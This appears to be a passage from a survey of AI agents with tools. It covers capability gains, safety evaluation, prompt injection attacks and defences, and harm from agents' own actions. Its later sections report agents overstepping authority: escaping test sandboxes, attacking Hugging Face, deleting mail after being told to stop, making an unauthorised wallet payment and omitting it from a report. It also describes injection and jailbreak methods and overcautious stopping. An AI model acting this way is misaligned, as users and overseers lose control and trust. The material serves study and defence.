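If *k* = 20 and the trajectory has a probability of 0.8 with the tool, its probability without the tool is less than one in a million. With *ε* = 0.001, the trajectory is in the support of the model with the tool but not in the support of the model without it.

The proof works because it assumes the function has no pattern. Most useful calculations have one, and a model can work through them in text if it has enough space. Lin and Xu therefore give a second proof, which limits each trajectory to a budget of *B* tokens, including the prompt and everything that passes to and from the tool. A program that checks every number from 1 to *n* takes a few dozen tokens whatever *n* is. If checking one number in text takes ten tokens, a budget of a million tokens runs out after 100,000 numbers. For any budget, some *n* is too large for the model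 to handle without tools.

This second result is about strategies, so a problem that is out of reach with one strategy may be solvable with another. A model that can't add the numbers from 1 to 10 million one by one can still get the answer in a few tokens with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The proof also ignores running time, even though a very short program can run for centuries. And it assumes that a model with tools can do everything it could do without them by not calling them. That is possible in principle, but training a model to use tools may change what it does in practice.

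Lin and Xu tested the idea with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and a Python interpreter. They allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and Omni-MATH-512 is a set of 512 very difficult problems:

| Test | One attempt, no tool (%) | One attempt, Python (%) | Any of 256 attempts, no tool (%) | Any of 256 attempts, Python (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
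| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

The model with Python solved some problems that the model without it never solved in 256 attempts, and these made up 15.4% of Omni-MATH-512. It failed on 1.8% of the set that the model without Python had solved. It also had an advantage of about 9% on the problems least suited to a standard algorithm. In one of these, the model guessed from a simple case that the answer was √3, tried other cases in Python, and then looked for an algebraic proof.

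However, the two models in this comparison have different weights. The model with Python had been trained with reinforcement learning, while the model without it was the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Lin and Xu point to earlier findings that reinforcement learning on text tends to improve results when a model gets one attempt but not when it gets hundreds, which makes training alone an unlikely explanation for the gap at 256 attempts. They had also trained a text-only version on the same problems, and comparing the Python model with that version over 256 attempts would have been a better test.

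### Objections

A model with a search engine may find the answers to a benchmark instead of working them out. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss HLE, had Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcripts for signs of copied answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Anthropic (2026) had earlier corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%, after an improved check found three more cases. Opus 5's gain of 8.4 points equals about 210 questions, so copying would have to be common and mostly undetected to explain all of it. That seems unlikely, but an automated reviewer can miss things, and outsiders haven't checked the transcripts. Copying is also much less likely to explain Lin and Xu's results, where the tool was a Python interpreter.

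Weak models have often gained little from tools. The smallest versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use them, and Voyager found far fewer items when GPT-3.5 wrote its code. But the gain depends on training as well as size. Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, gained 15 to 17 points per attempt once it had learned to use Python. On HLE, the model with the lowest score without tools had the largest gain in the table, although DeepSeek may have used different tools from Anthropic. Small gains in weak models matter little for safety tests, which mostly concern the strongest models.

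Tools can lower accuracy if a model calls them needlessly or if training rewards it for calling them. Lin and Xu wanted their model to run code earlier, so they first added a small bonus for early calls on top of the reward for correct answers. They trained with a variant of GRPO, so when every attempt in a group was correct, the reward for correctness cancelled out and only the bonus remained. About half of the correct answers then received a penalty for calling Python later than average, and training collapsed.

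They fixed this by calculating the score for correctness first and then adding a bonus too small to reverse it. The average number of code calls per problem on AIME 2025 rose from 1.3 to 3.3 with no measurable change in accuracy, so more calls don't necessarily help or harm. Models can also use tools too little, as when o3 Pro failed tasks without calling any. In a safety test, it is sensible to run the model both with and without tools and use the better result for each kind of task.

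The strongest objection is that later models can do without tools what earlier ones needed tools for. Opus 5 scored 56.3% on HLE without tools, nearly as high as Opus 4.8 with them, and its results on the IMO and ArxivMath are already so high that a code interpreter could add little. If this trend held across all tasks, testing with tools would matter less each year.

On HLE, the gain from tools has not shrunk so far as models have improved. Without tools, Opus 5 scored 6.5 points higher than Opus 4.8, yet it gained slightly more from tools than Opus 4.8 did. ArxivMath left room for an improvement of only 9.2 points, so a small gain there doesn't show that tools are useless for harder mathematics. Better training can replace a calculator for many problems, but it can't provide information about events after the training data ends or access to a company's private records, and it can't send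 an email.

### Testing a model at its best

The second step of the argument, that users will attach tools, is well supported. Stein's census shows that people already install public tool servers in large numbers, and developers sell their models with tools included. Adding tools was cheap even when it required extra training. For WebGPT, the extra training took an estimated 0.01% of the original compute. At that share, adding a browser to a model as expensive as GPT-4, which cost roughly $50 million to train, would have cost about $5,000. A developer that offers a model only through an API can monitor or restrict some uses, as Davidson and colleagues note. It has much less control once other people can download the weights.

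The third step needs a qualification, because a test without tools understates a model's capability only on tasks where tools help. Such a test would have been nearly accurate for Opus 5 on ArxivMath but badly wrong for work that requires a browser. Evaluators don't know in advance which dangerous tasks tools will help with, so they try to bring out a model's best possible performance, which is called elicitation.

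Elicitation includes testing models as agents with tools, not only on their own. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Kinniment and colleagues at the organisation now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The study gave four agents tasks that an AI system might need to do to copy itself and survive without human help. The agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a set of files, but none could do harder ones such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to attempt an attack rather than just describe one.

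To measure what a model can do, evaluators also remove safeguards that would hide an ability. For some tests Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has no safeguards, and OpenAI turned off Astra's production safeguards to measure its cyber abilities. Leaving safeguards on can have a large effect. When Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5 on FrontierBench, a set of difficult technical tasks, safety filters interrupted 26% of the attempts and passed the blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's score of 33.7% partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

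Prompts and settings also affect measured capability. On FrontierCode, a coding test, Opus 5 did worse at its highest levels of reasoning effort because it made unrequested changes. A brief instruction to stay within the task restored its performance on most of the affected problems. An evaluator who tried only the highest setting with the standard prompt would have underestimated the model.

No evaluator can try every tool and prompt that users will later invent. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend using the best ones available, treating the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, and adding a safety buffer so that protective measures start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. A model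 that succeeded in 10% of attempts on six of ten tasks, and never on the others, would have reached that threshold with an average success rate of only 6%.

A buffer of this kind can restrict a model that would never have become dangerous. Its right size depends on how much future tools and techniques will add to a model's capability when people combine them. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns but had too little data to estimate a maximum.

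## Attacks through what an agent reads or installs

Many tools that make an agent more capable also expose it to text written by strangers. A search tool returns web pages, a mail tool returns messages from anyone who knows the address, and an MCP server supplies tool descriptions written by its operator. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in this text for the agent to follow.

### Instructions and data in one stream

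Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, attribute the problem to language models operating directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. The harness puts the system message, the user's request and every tool result into the same context. Markers label each part, and developers train models to ignore instructions inside tool results, but nothing outside the model enforces this. By contrast, a program can send a database a command and a customer's name separately, so the database treats the name only as data.

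In this kind of injection, the user is the victim and has usually asked for something harmless, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and tries to get help that the model should refuse. Researchers call this kind of injection indirect to distinguish it from direct injection, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against indirect injection, because the attacker may want something ordinary. An assistant should forward a contract if its user asks, but not if the request appears in an incoming email, so the model has to keep track of where each request came from.

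### A leak that needs three abilities

Suppose an assistant can read a user's incoming mail, open private files and send messages. An attacker sends the user an email with a disguised instruction to find a contract and send it to an outside address. The user asks for a summary of the day's mail. If the model follows the attacker's instruction, it opens the contract, sends it, and writes a normal summary. The attacker never has access to the user's computer or password.

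Removing any one of the three abilities stops this leak:

| Ability removed | Why the contract doesn't leak | What the attacker might still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outsiders' mail | The attacker's text never reaches the model | Nothing by this route |
| Opening private files | The model has no contract to send | An unwanted message in the user's name |
| Sending messages | The model can read the contract but can't pass it on | A summary that leaves out an urgent email |

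It is easy to leave one of these abilities in place by accident. The inbox is private too, so an assistant without access to files could still leak other emails. A browser tool can also send data out, because the address of a page it requests can contain text from a file. Anthropic warns that injection is especially dangerous when a model can both see private data and act for the user. Stein adds that agents with access to the open web are more likely to encounter injected instructions.

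### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, tests agents in four simulated environments. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote ordinary user tasks and attackers' goals for each one, then paired every task with every goal in the same environment:

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attackers' goals | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
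| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one travel case, the user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, while the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The attacker's text appears in data that the agent must read to do the user's task.

The benchmark has three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which it achieves the attacker's goal. An agent that stops whenever it sees suspicious text would have a very low attack success rate, but its utility under attack would also be low. Ordinary code checks the results, because an injection that fools the agent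 might also fool a language model acting as judge.

The first results, now out of date, came from models of 2024, which completed less than 66% of the tasks even without attacks. Against GPT-4o, an injection that used the correct names of the model and the user succeeded in 47.7% of cases, and getting either name wrong roughly halved that rate. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task too.

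### Attack success rates in 2026

A success rate for prompt injection is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The model must therefore have resisted some attacks almost every time and others much less reliably.

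In July 2026 Anthropic tested newer models on 28 scenarios from Gray Swan, using 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 |
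| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9 |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a success rate of 8.5% against Astra within 15 attempts, but that test used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of Gray Swan's competition. The success rate against Sol was 27.0% in OpenAI's test and 20.0% in Anthropic's, so Astra's 8.5% isn't comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%.

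These tests used fixed lists of attacks, but a determined attacker adapts, so Anthropic also used an automated attacker that had learned from earlier models. It made 200 attempts per scenario against Opus 5 and succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 coding scenarios, although only 0.56% of all attempts worked.

Results also vary between kinds of task. Mythos 5 did nearly as well as Opus 5 on the Gray Swan attacks, but in Anthropic's browser test, attackers with ten attempts succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios against Mythos 5 and in 11 against Opus 5. Both models ran with extended thinking and without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. A developer building a browser agent therefore can't rely on a model's score in coding.

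Gray Swan also ran a public attack competition with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, most of them from 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user. For example, one attack had to make a mail assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

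Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, since participants could see the conversation and knew which tool call they had to cause. The success rates themselves are doubtful as an upper bound because they average over beginners and experts, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. An expert with the same information would probably do better than the average. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

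Even a low success rate matters if many agents read the same text. At 0.2% per attempt, one hostile web page that 100,000 agents read would succeed about 200 times.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

Since the model reads tool descriptions before it calls anything, the operator of an MCP server can write a description that misrepresents the tool or contains instructions about other tools. A weather tool's description, for example, could include an instruction to pass the contents of a file as an extra argument. The model reads this even if the user never asks about the weather. If the server runs on the operator's own computers, the operator can also change the description after the user has approved the tool.

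Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers a study of 542,207 software components by Ox Security, a security vendor. Of the MCP servers that Ox Security flagged, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% contained code that runs during installation or import. These figures don't show how common poisoning is among all servers. The study also found that 67% of the MCP servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled, where nobody else could check the code. And 82% were malicious from the first version the researchers saw, so a tool that only watches for suspicious changes would miss most of them.

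### Malicious skills

An agent skill can contain both instructions and scripts, so an attacker can write a script that steals data directly or instructions that get the agent to steal the data with permissions it already has.

The best-documented case is ClawHavoc, a campaign in which attackers uploaded malicious skills to a marketplace called ClawHub. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites Cisco's count of more than 800 malicious skills, about 20% of the marketplace. Jiang and colleagues put the number at nearly 1,200. The skills stole API keys, cryptocurrency wallets and passwords saved in browsers.

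Malicious skills are much rarer in a broader sample. A study that Ou and colleagues describe collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of them, or 0.16%. That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out malicious skills that the researchers couldn't confirm. The overall rate matters less than where a user gets skills, since one campaign can fill a large part of a single marketplace.

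Detecting malicious skills is difficult because harmless skills do many of the same things. A skill for deploying software needs network access and shell commands, while a skill for formatting documents usually doesn't. Ou and colleagues' detector, SkillLite, therefore uses ordinary code to find sensitive operations and a small language model to identify the skill's stated purpose. The model then checks whether that purpose explains the operations.

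They measure its accuracy by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged skills that are malicious) with recall *R* (the share of malicious skills that it flags):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The detector SkillLite scored 0.905 and 0.966 on two benchmarks, but 0.807 on a set with malicious skills from real marketplaces. Other detectors scored lower. Earlier work found that detectors have more trouble with prompt injection and attempts to control the agent.

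A detector would probably have lower precision in a marketplace than these scores suggest, because malicious skills are rare there. Suppose it catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among the 98,380 skills, it would catch 141 of the 157 malicious ones but flag about 980 harmless ones, so only one in eight flagged skills would be malicious. People would have to review the flagged skills, or developers would lose access to useful ones.

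### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions, often using attacks written by another model. OpenAI reports that this kind of training helped reduce the share of attacks that succeeded in its internal test from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two collections of successful attacks. The copy trained on 7,132 attacks failed in up to 19 of 40 difficult test cases, while the copy trained on 4,282 failed in up to 11. Forty cases are few, but three of the four setups showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that the larger collection mostly contained rewordings of a few tricks.

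They then rewarded the attacking model for finding new techniques, and trained the agent to check whether each action served the user's request. The agent completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% before, so the training did not measurably reduce its usefulness. Training lowers the odds of a successful attack, but attackers with about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the difficult cases. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

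Spotlighting, a less resource-intensive method, marks untrusted text in the prompt. In tests in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), it reduced attack success against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 11.1% to 8.1%, but made almost no difference for Kimi K2.5 (17.4% and 17.5%). Neither model did worse on ordinary tasks.

Filters inspect tool results before the model acts on them, but they may discard data the user needs along with the attack. With a filter called PromptGuard, Qwen3-4B completed only 16% of users' tasks under one kind of attack. In AgentDojo, a detector that stopped the agent whenever it found an injection raised so many false alarms that the agent also did badly without attacks.

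Anthropic combines a filter on incoming text with another that blocks dangerous tool calls. With both active, attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 browser scenarios against Opus 5 and succeeded in none. This is a strong result, but with a sample of this size, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be about 2%. Anthropic reports no loss of usefulness alongside it. All such results depend on the attacker, and Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have easily bypassed defences that once reported no successful attacks.

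### Fewer permissions and confirmation by the user

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. For AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted data, which reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. With this defence, an assistant that only had to summarise mail would be able to read mail but not send it.

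The method can't help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the cases. It also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. And if an assistant keeps its context between tasks, an injection could tell it to wait until the user's next request gives it the right tools. (MCP's authorization rules don't solve this either, since a server with permission can still return hostile text.)

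Restrictions can also make agents less useful. In *INFUSE* (2026), another injection benchmark, a privilege-control system called Progent reduced usefulness by 64–75% on three of four models without clearly reducing attacks. The researchers had adapted Progent for command-line agents, so other versions might do better.

Asking the user to confirm important actions could stop the mail assistant's leak if the request shows the outside address and the attached contract. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to ask. In a test of unintended actions without an attacker, this policy reduced Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. OpenAI doesn't report how many extra questions users had to answer. The test also doesn't show how well confirmation works against injection, because injected text could include an instruction to skip the question. A harness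 that enforces the pause itself prevents the model from skipping it, but users who receive dozens of requests may start to approve them without reading.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from 2025, defends against attacks without relying on the model to recognise them. It uses two language models and an interpreter. The planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a plan as restricted Python code. The quarantined model extracts values from the untrusted text but can't call tools. The interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

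For example, a user might ask the assistant to send Anna the file that she requested in her last email. The plan could be:

```python
mail = get_last_email(sender="anna@company.example")
title = quarantined_model("Which file does this request?", mail)
document = find_file(title)
send_message(to="anna@company.example", attachment=document)
```

If an attacker has tampered with the email, its text can't add a line to the plan or change the recipient, but it can still change `title`, so that the assistant fetches a list of salaries instead of the meeting notes. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against written policies. If Anna isn't allowed to read the salary list, the interpreter blocks the message.

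*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than tool filtering or spotlighting in tests on AgentDojo, with a comparatively modest loss of utility. *ToolFence* (2026) found in its own tests that CaMeL is much slower than filters and prompt-based defences, because the planning model has to write longer programs. INFUSE found no clear benefit from a simpler gate based on CaMeL's idea, but the gate left out the interpreter and the quarantined model, so the result is weak evidence against the full design.

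CaMeL suits tasks that the planning model can lay out in advance. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever Anna's email says, the email has to determine the actions, and the separation no longer works. Isolation also doesn't ensure that the extracted values are true. Debenedetti and colleagues had already pointed out this problem for isolated designs in 2024, with the example of a hotel listing that persuades a model to recommend that hotel. The agent then follows its plan exactly and leaks nothing, but the user still gets the hotel the attacker chose.

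## Harm from the agent's own actions and from its users

An agent can cause harm without an outside attacker. It may misunderstand its task or take a step its user ruled out, or the user may want something harmful. Stein argues that in all these cases the model determines what the agent tends to attempt, and its tools determine whether the attempt can do damage.

A simple sum captures the argument. Let *A* be the agent's action space, *p*(*a*) the chance that the model attempts action *a* in one run, *s*(*a*) the chance that something stops the action in time, and *d*(*a*) the damage that remains after any repair. Then

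expected harm per run = Σ *p*(*a*) · (1 − *s*(*a*)) · *d*(*a*), over all actions *a* in *A*

### A false report, an edited file and a payment

Suppose an agent that handles invoices makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 runs. What the mistake costs depends on the agent's tools.

If the agent can only read, it might still tell the manager that a paid invoice for €1,200 is open, and the manager might pay it again. The agent's final reply belongs in the action space too, because it can cause harm through what a person does with it. Taking away action tools therefore doesn't reduce the expected harm to zero, but it does give a person the chance to check the invoice before paying.

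If the agent can edit files, it might overwrite the amounts in a spreadsheet. Restoring an earlier version might cost €10 of somebody's time, but this fixes the problem only if the agent can't also overwrite that version and someone notices the error before other people use the wrong figures.

If the agent can make payments, it might send €1,200 to the wrong account. A bank can sometimes recover a transfer, but a cryptocurrency payment usually can't be reversed. Without checks, the expected harm is 0.001 × €1,200 = €1.20 per run, compared with €0.01 for the file editor. The model is equally unreliable in both cases, but a mistake with the payment tool costs 120 times as much. An approval step that catches nine in ten wrong payments would reduce the expected harm to €0.12 per run.

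The sum assumes that the model's tendencies don't depend on its tools, which is doubtful. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two models the same banking requests with and without a transfer tool. The rules prohibited any transfer above $1,000. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 70B never wrote anything that broke the rules, but with it the model attempted or made prohibited transfers in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on the kind of request.

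Both models are old, and the experiment covered only one kind of task. It also compared what a model wrote in chat with what it did with a tool, so it doesn't prove that the tool changed an underlying tendency. But the result is good evidence that evaluators can't infer *p*(*a*) from a model's refusals in conversation.

### ToolEmu: a model plays the tools

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2023, tests agents for dangerous mistakes without giving them access to real accounts. When the agent calls a tool, GPT-4 writes a response the tool might have returned. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), ToolEmu has 144 test cases and 311 simulated tools, and a test takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox.

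The users in these cases mean no harm but leave out something important. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes a request to give Alice Smith access to a home for a delivery. A careful agent asks for clarification, because otherwise it may let in the wrong person. A language model then scores the run from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness.

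Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu flagged to be real risks. A later paper, *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), ran several agents on the same cases, and its evaluator flagged 524 of 934 runs, or 56%. If 68.8% of those flags were also correct, about 39% of the runs would involve real risks, though the two evaluators may not be equally accurate.

Bonagiri and colleagues reran ToolEmu with 12 newer models. GPT-5 had the highest safety score, 1.78, and the three Llama models scored below 0.5. Telling the agents to stop whenever they could not rule out bad consequences raised the average safety score by 0.40. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, and its helpfulness hardly changed even though it now stopped in 72% of cases.

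These cases were designed so that going ahead is risky, and the model's helpfulness was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, so the results probably understate how much caution would reduce helpfulness in ordinary use. An assistant that abandoned 72% of ordinary tasks would be close to useless.

### AgentHarm: the user wants harm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on openly malicious user requests. The benchmark has 110 basic tasks, or 440 with variants, in 11 categories such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Its 104 tools are harmless imitations written in ordinary code, so the same call always gets the same response.

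In one task, the user asks the agent to find a forger and order a fake passport. A grading program checks whether the agent called the three necessary tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model checks only whether the email orders the passport. An agent that refuses gets a harm score of zero, while one that tries but gets confused gets partial credit.

The researchers also tried a jailbreak that they had adapted from one for chatbots:

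| Model | Harm score (%) | Refusals (%) | Harm score with jailbreak (%) | Refusals with jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2 | 1.1 | 80.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7 | 78.5 | 56.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5 | 85.2 | 68.7 | 16.7 |

The jailbreak didn't make the agents noticeably less competent. On the tasks it no longer refused, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, almost the same as its 82.0% on harmless versions of the tasks. All of these models date from 2024. The tasks are easier than real crimes because the simulated forger always has a website and an email address, so AgentHarm measures agents' willingness to do harm much better than their ability to do it.

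### Tests from 2026

A joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in several languages. Its two unnamed models behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of tests. The best results for any model and type of risk were about 60–70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise with chatbots. The size of this gap is uncertain because the exercises used different models and topics, and technical failures made some of the agents' behaviour hard to judge.

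More of the recent work concerns agents that exceed their instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 44 real cases of this and turned them into 286 tasks. In one task, the agent is allowed to read a programming forum to diagnose an error but not to post there. One agent found the right fix but also published sensitive code in a forum reply. A benchmark that checked only for the fix would have counted that run as a success.

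Four models overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with each model tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Sol's rate rose to 18.9% in Anthropic's harness. Higher reasoning effort made no overall difference. Ordinary pressures in the task led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%).

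Zhang and colleagues' tasks reproduce situations in which agents had already gone beyond what users authorised. Their results therefore don't support the claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. The rate in everyday work could be far lower.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar rate with 11 models on 201 office tasks. The agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When a request was ambiguous, they broke the task's rules 38.8% of the time by acting when they should have asked.

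### Mistakes and misuse outside tests

Stein reports that agents in real use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records by mistake. The agents could do this because they had tools for running code and modifying databases.

An agent can act without approval even when its user has told it to wait. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) relays Summer Yue's own account of connecting an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email in February 2026. Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting mail and kept going after she messaged it to stop, so she had to run to her computer.

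The likely cause is compaction, in which the harness summarises a long history to shorten the context. Yue's inbox was much larger than her earlier test inbox, and her instruction to wait was apparently lost in the summary. Denying the agent permission to delete mail would have enforced the same rule regardless of what was in its context.

Agents have also been misused outside tests. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers exploited general-purpose tools for running code, according to Stein. Such tools are hard to withdraw because legitimate programmers also need them.

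### The unauthorised acts of 2026

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, they were doing a cybersecurity test, and no person had told them to attack the company. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected their systems.

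OpenAI has since published more incidents, and its disclosure page listed 19 by mid-October, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* and The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* give more details of the latest four, all from June. The table includes three of these. In the fourth, an agent reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated.

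| Incident | Access the agent had | Result | Who established it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | A test environment meant to be isolated | Agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers' worker processes | OpenAI and METR |
| Another company's systems, reported in August | A test environment connected to the internet by mistake | A Meta model changed internal systems | A news outlet, then Meta |
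| Hospital data, June | The web, for research | A model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission | OpenAI |
| An organisation's internal system, June | The web, to find public data | A model made changes and downloaded 147,451 non-public rows | OpenAI |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, June | The web, to update a trading app | A model paid fees from a stranger's wallet | OpenAI |

Google and Anthropic have also acknowledged incidents, and both blamed test environments that they had left connected to the internet. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases, in which agents sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form against instructions. Cross writes for a small news site, so this account needs more caution than the others.

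The wallet incident resembles the irreversible payment in the invoice example, but the money was test currency with no market value. The model's written reasoning included the question of whether the payment was ethical, followed by the conclusion that the owner had effectively abandoned the funds. Its final report omitted the unauthorised payment, and OpenAI did not discover the incident until September.

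In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the model's answers as correct. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whom Forlini quotes, suspects that earlier training rewarded undetected cheating in the same way and so contributed to the Hugging Face attack. This hypothesis is plausible, but outsiders can't examine the training runs to test it.

### Why incidents don't give a rate

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, which sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. The rate of harm can't be calculated from this count because nobody knows how many runs ended harmlessly. It would be about one in 5,300 if the cases came from a million runs, but one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion.

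Surveys have a similar problem. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 49.8% of more than 380 security and technology professionals had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised agent action at their organisation within a year. The survey comes from Salt Labs, part of another security company, and it mixes suspicions with confirmed cases. Even if every suspicion was right, the figure wouldn't mean that agents often misbehave. If the chance per run is *p*, the chance of at least one incident in *n* independent runs is

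1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A company with 10,000 runs a year would have about a 50% chance of an incident if only one run in 14,000 went wrong.

Comparing companies by their disclosures is also unreliable. OpenAI's long list may reflect more incidents, a more thorough search or greater openness, and OpenAI has warned that its disclosures don't indicate how often such behaviour occurs. Many incidents happened in training or testing, where models may have different tasks and safeguards from the models customers use. There are probably more cases than are known, since OpenAI found most of its own months after they happened. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions a possible investigation of tens of thousands of breaches involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, but this is unconfirmed.

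The benchmarks have a known number of runs but use artificial tasks, and the incidents come from real systems whose total number of runs is unknown. A random sample of ordinary runs, with people checking the harness's records, would give a usable rate of harm.

### Permissions, sandboxes, logs and approval

Narrower permissions directly limit the actions an agent can take, and they need not prevent useful work. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. In 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without the agent exceeding its authority.

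Permissions are hard to keep up to date. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) notes that companies usually grant access by role, which changes slowly, while an agent's assignment can change every hour. In its experiments, a program that enforced the current assignment prevented most of the harm when agents had a legitimate way to succeed. Agents could still harm one another by misreporting the state of their own tasks, because permissions do little to prevent false reports, as with the read-only invoice agent.

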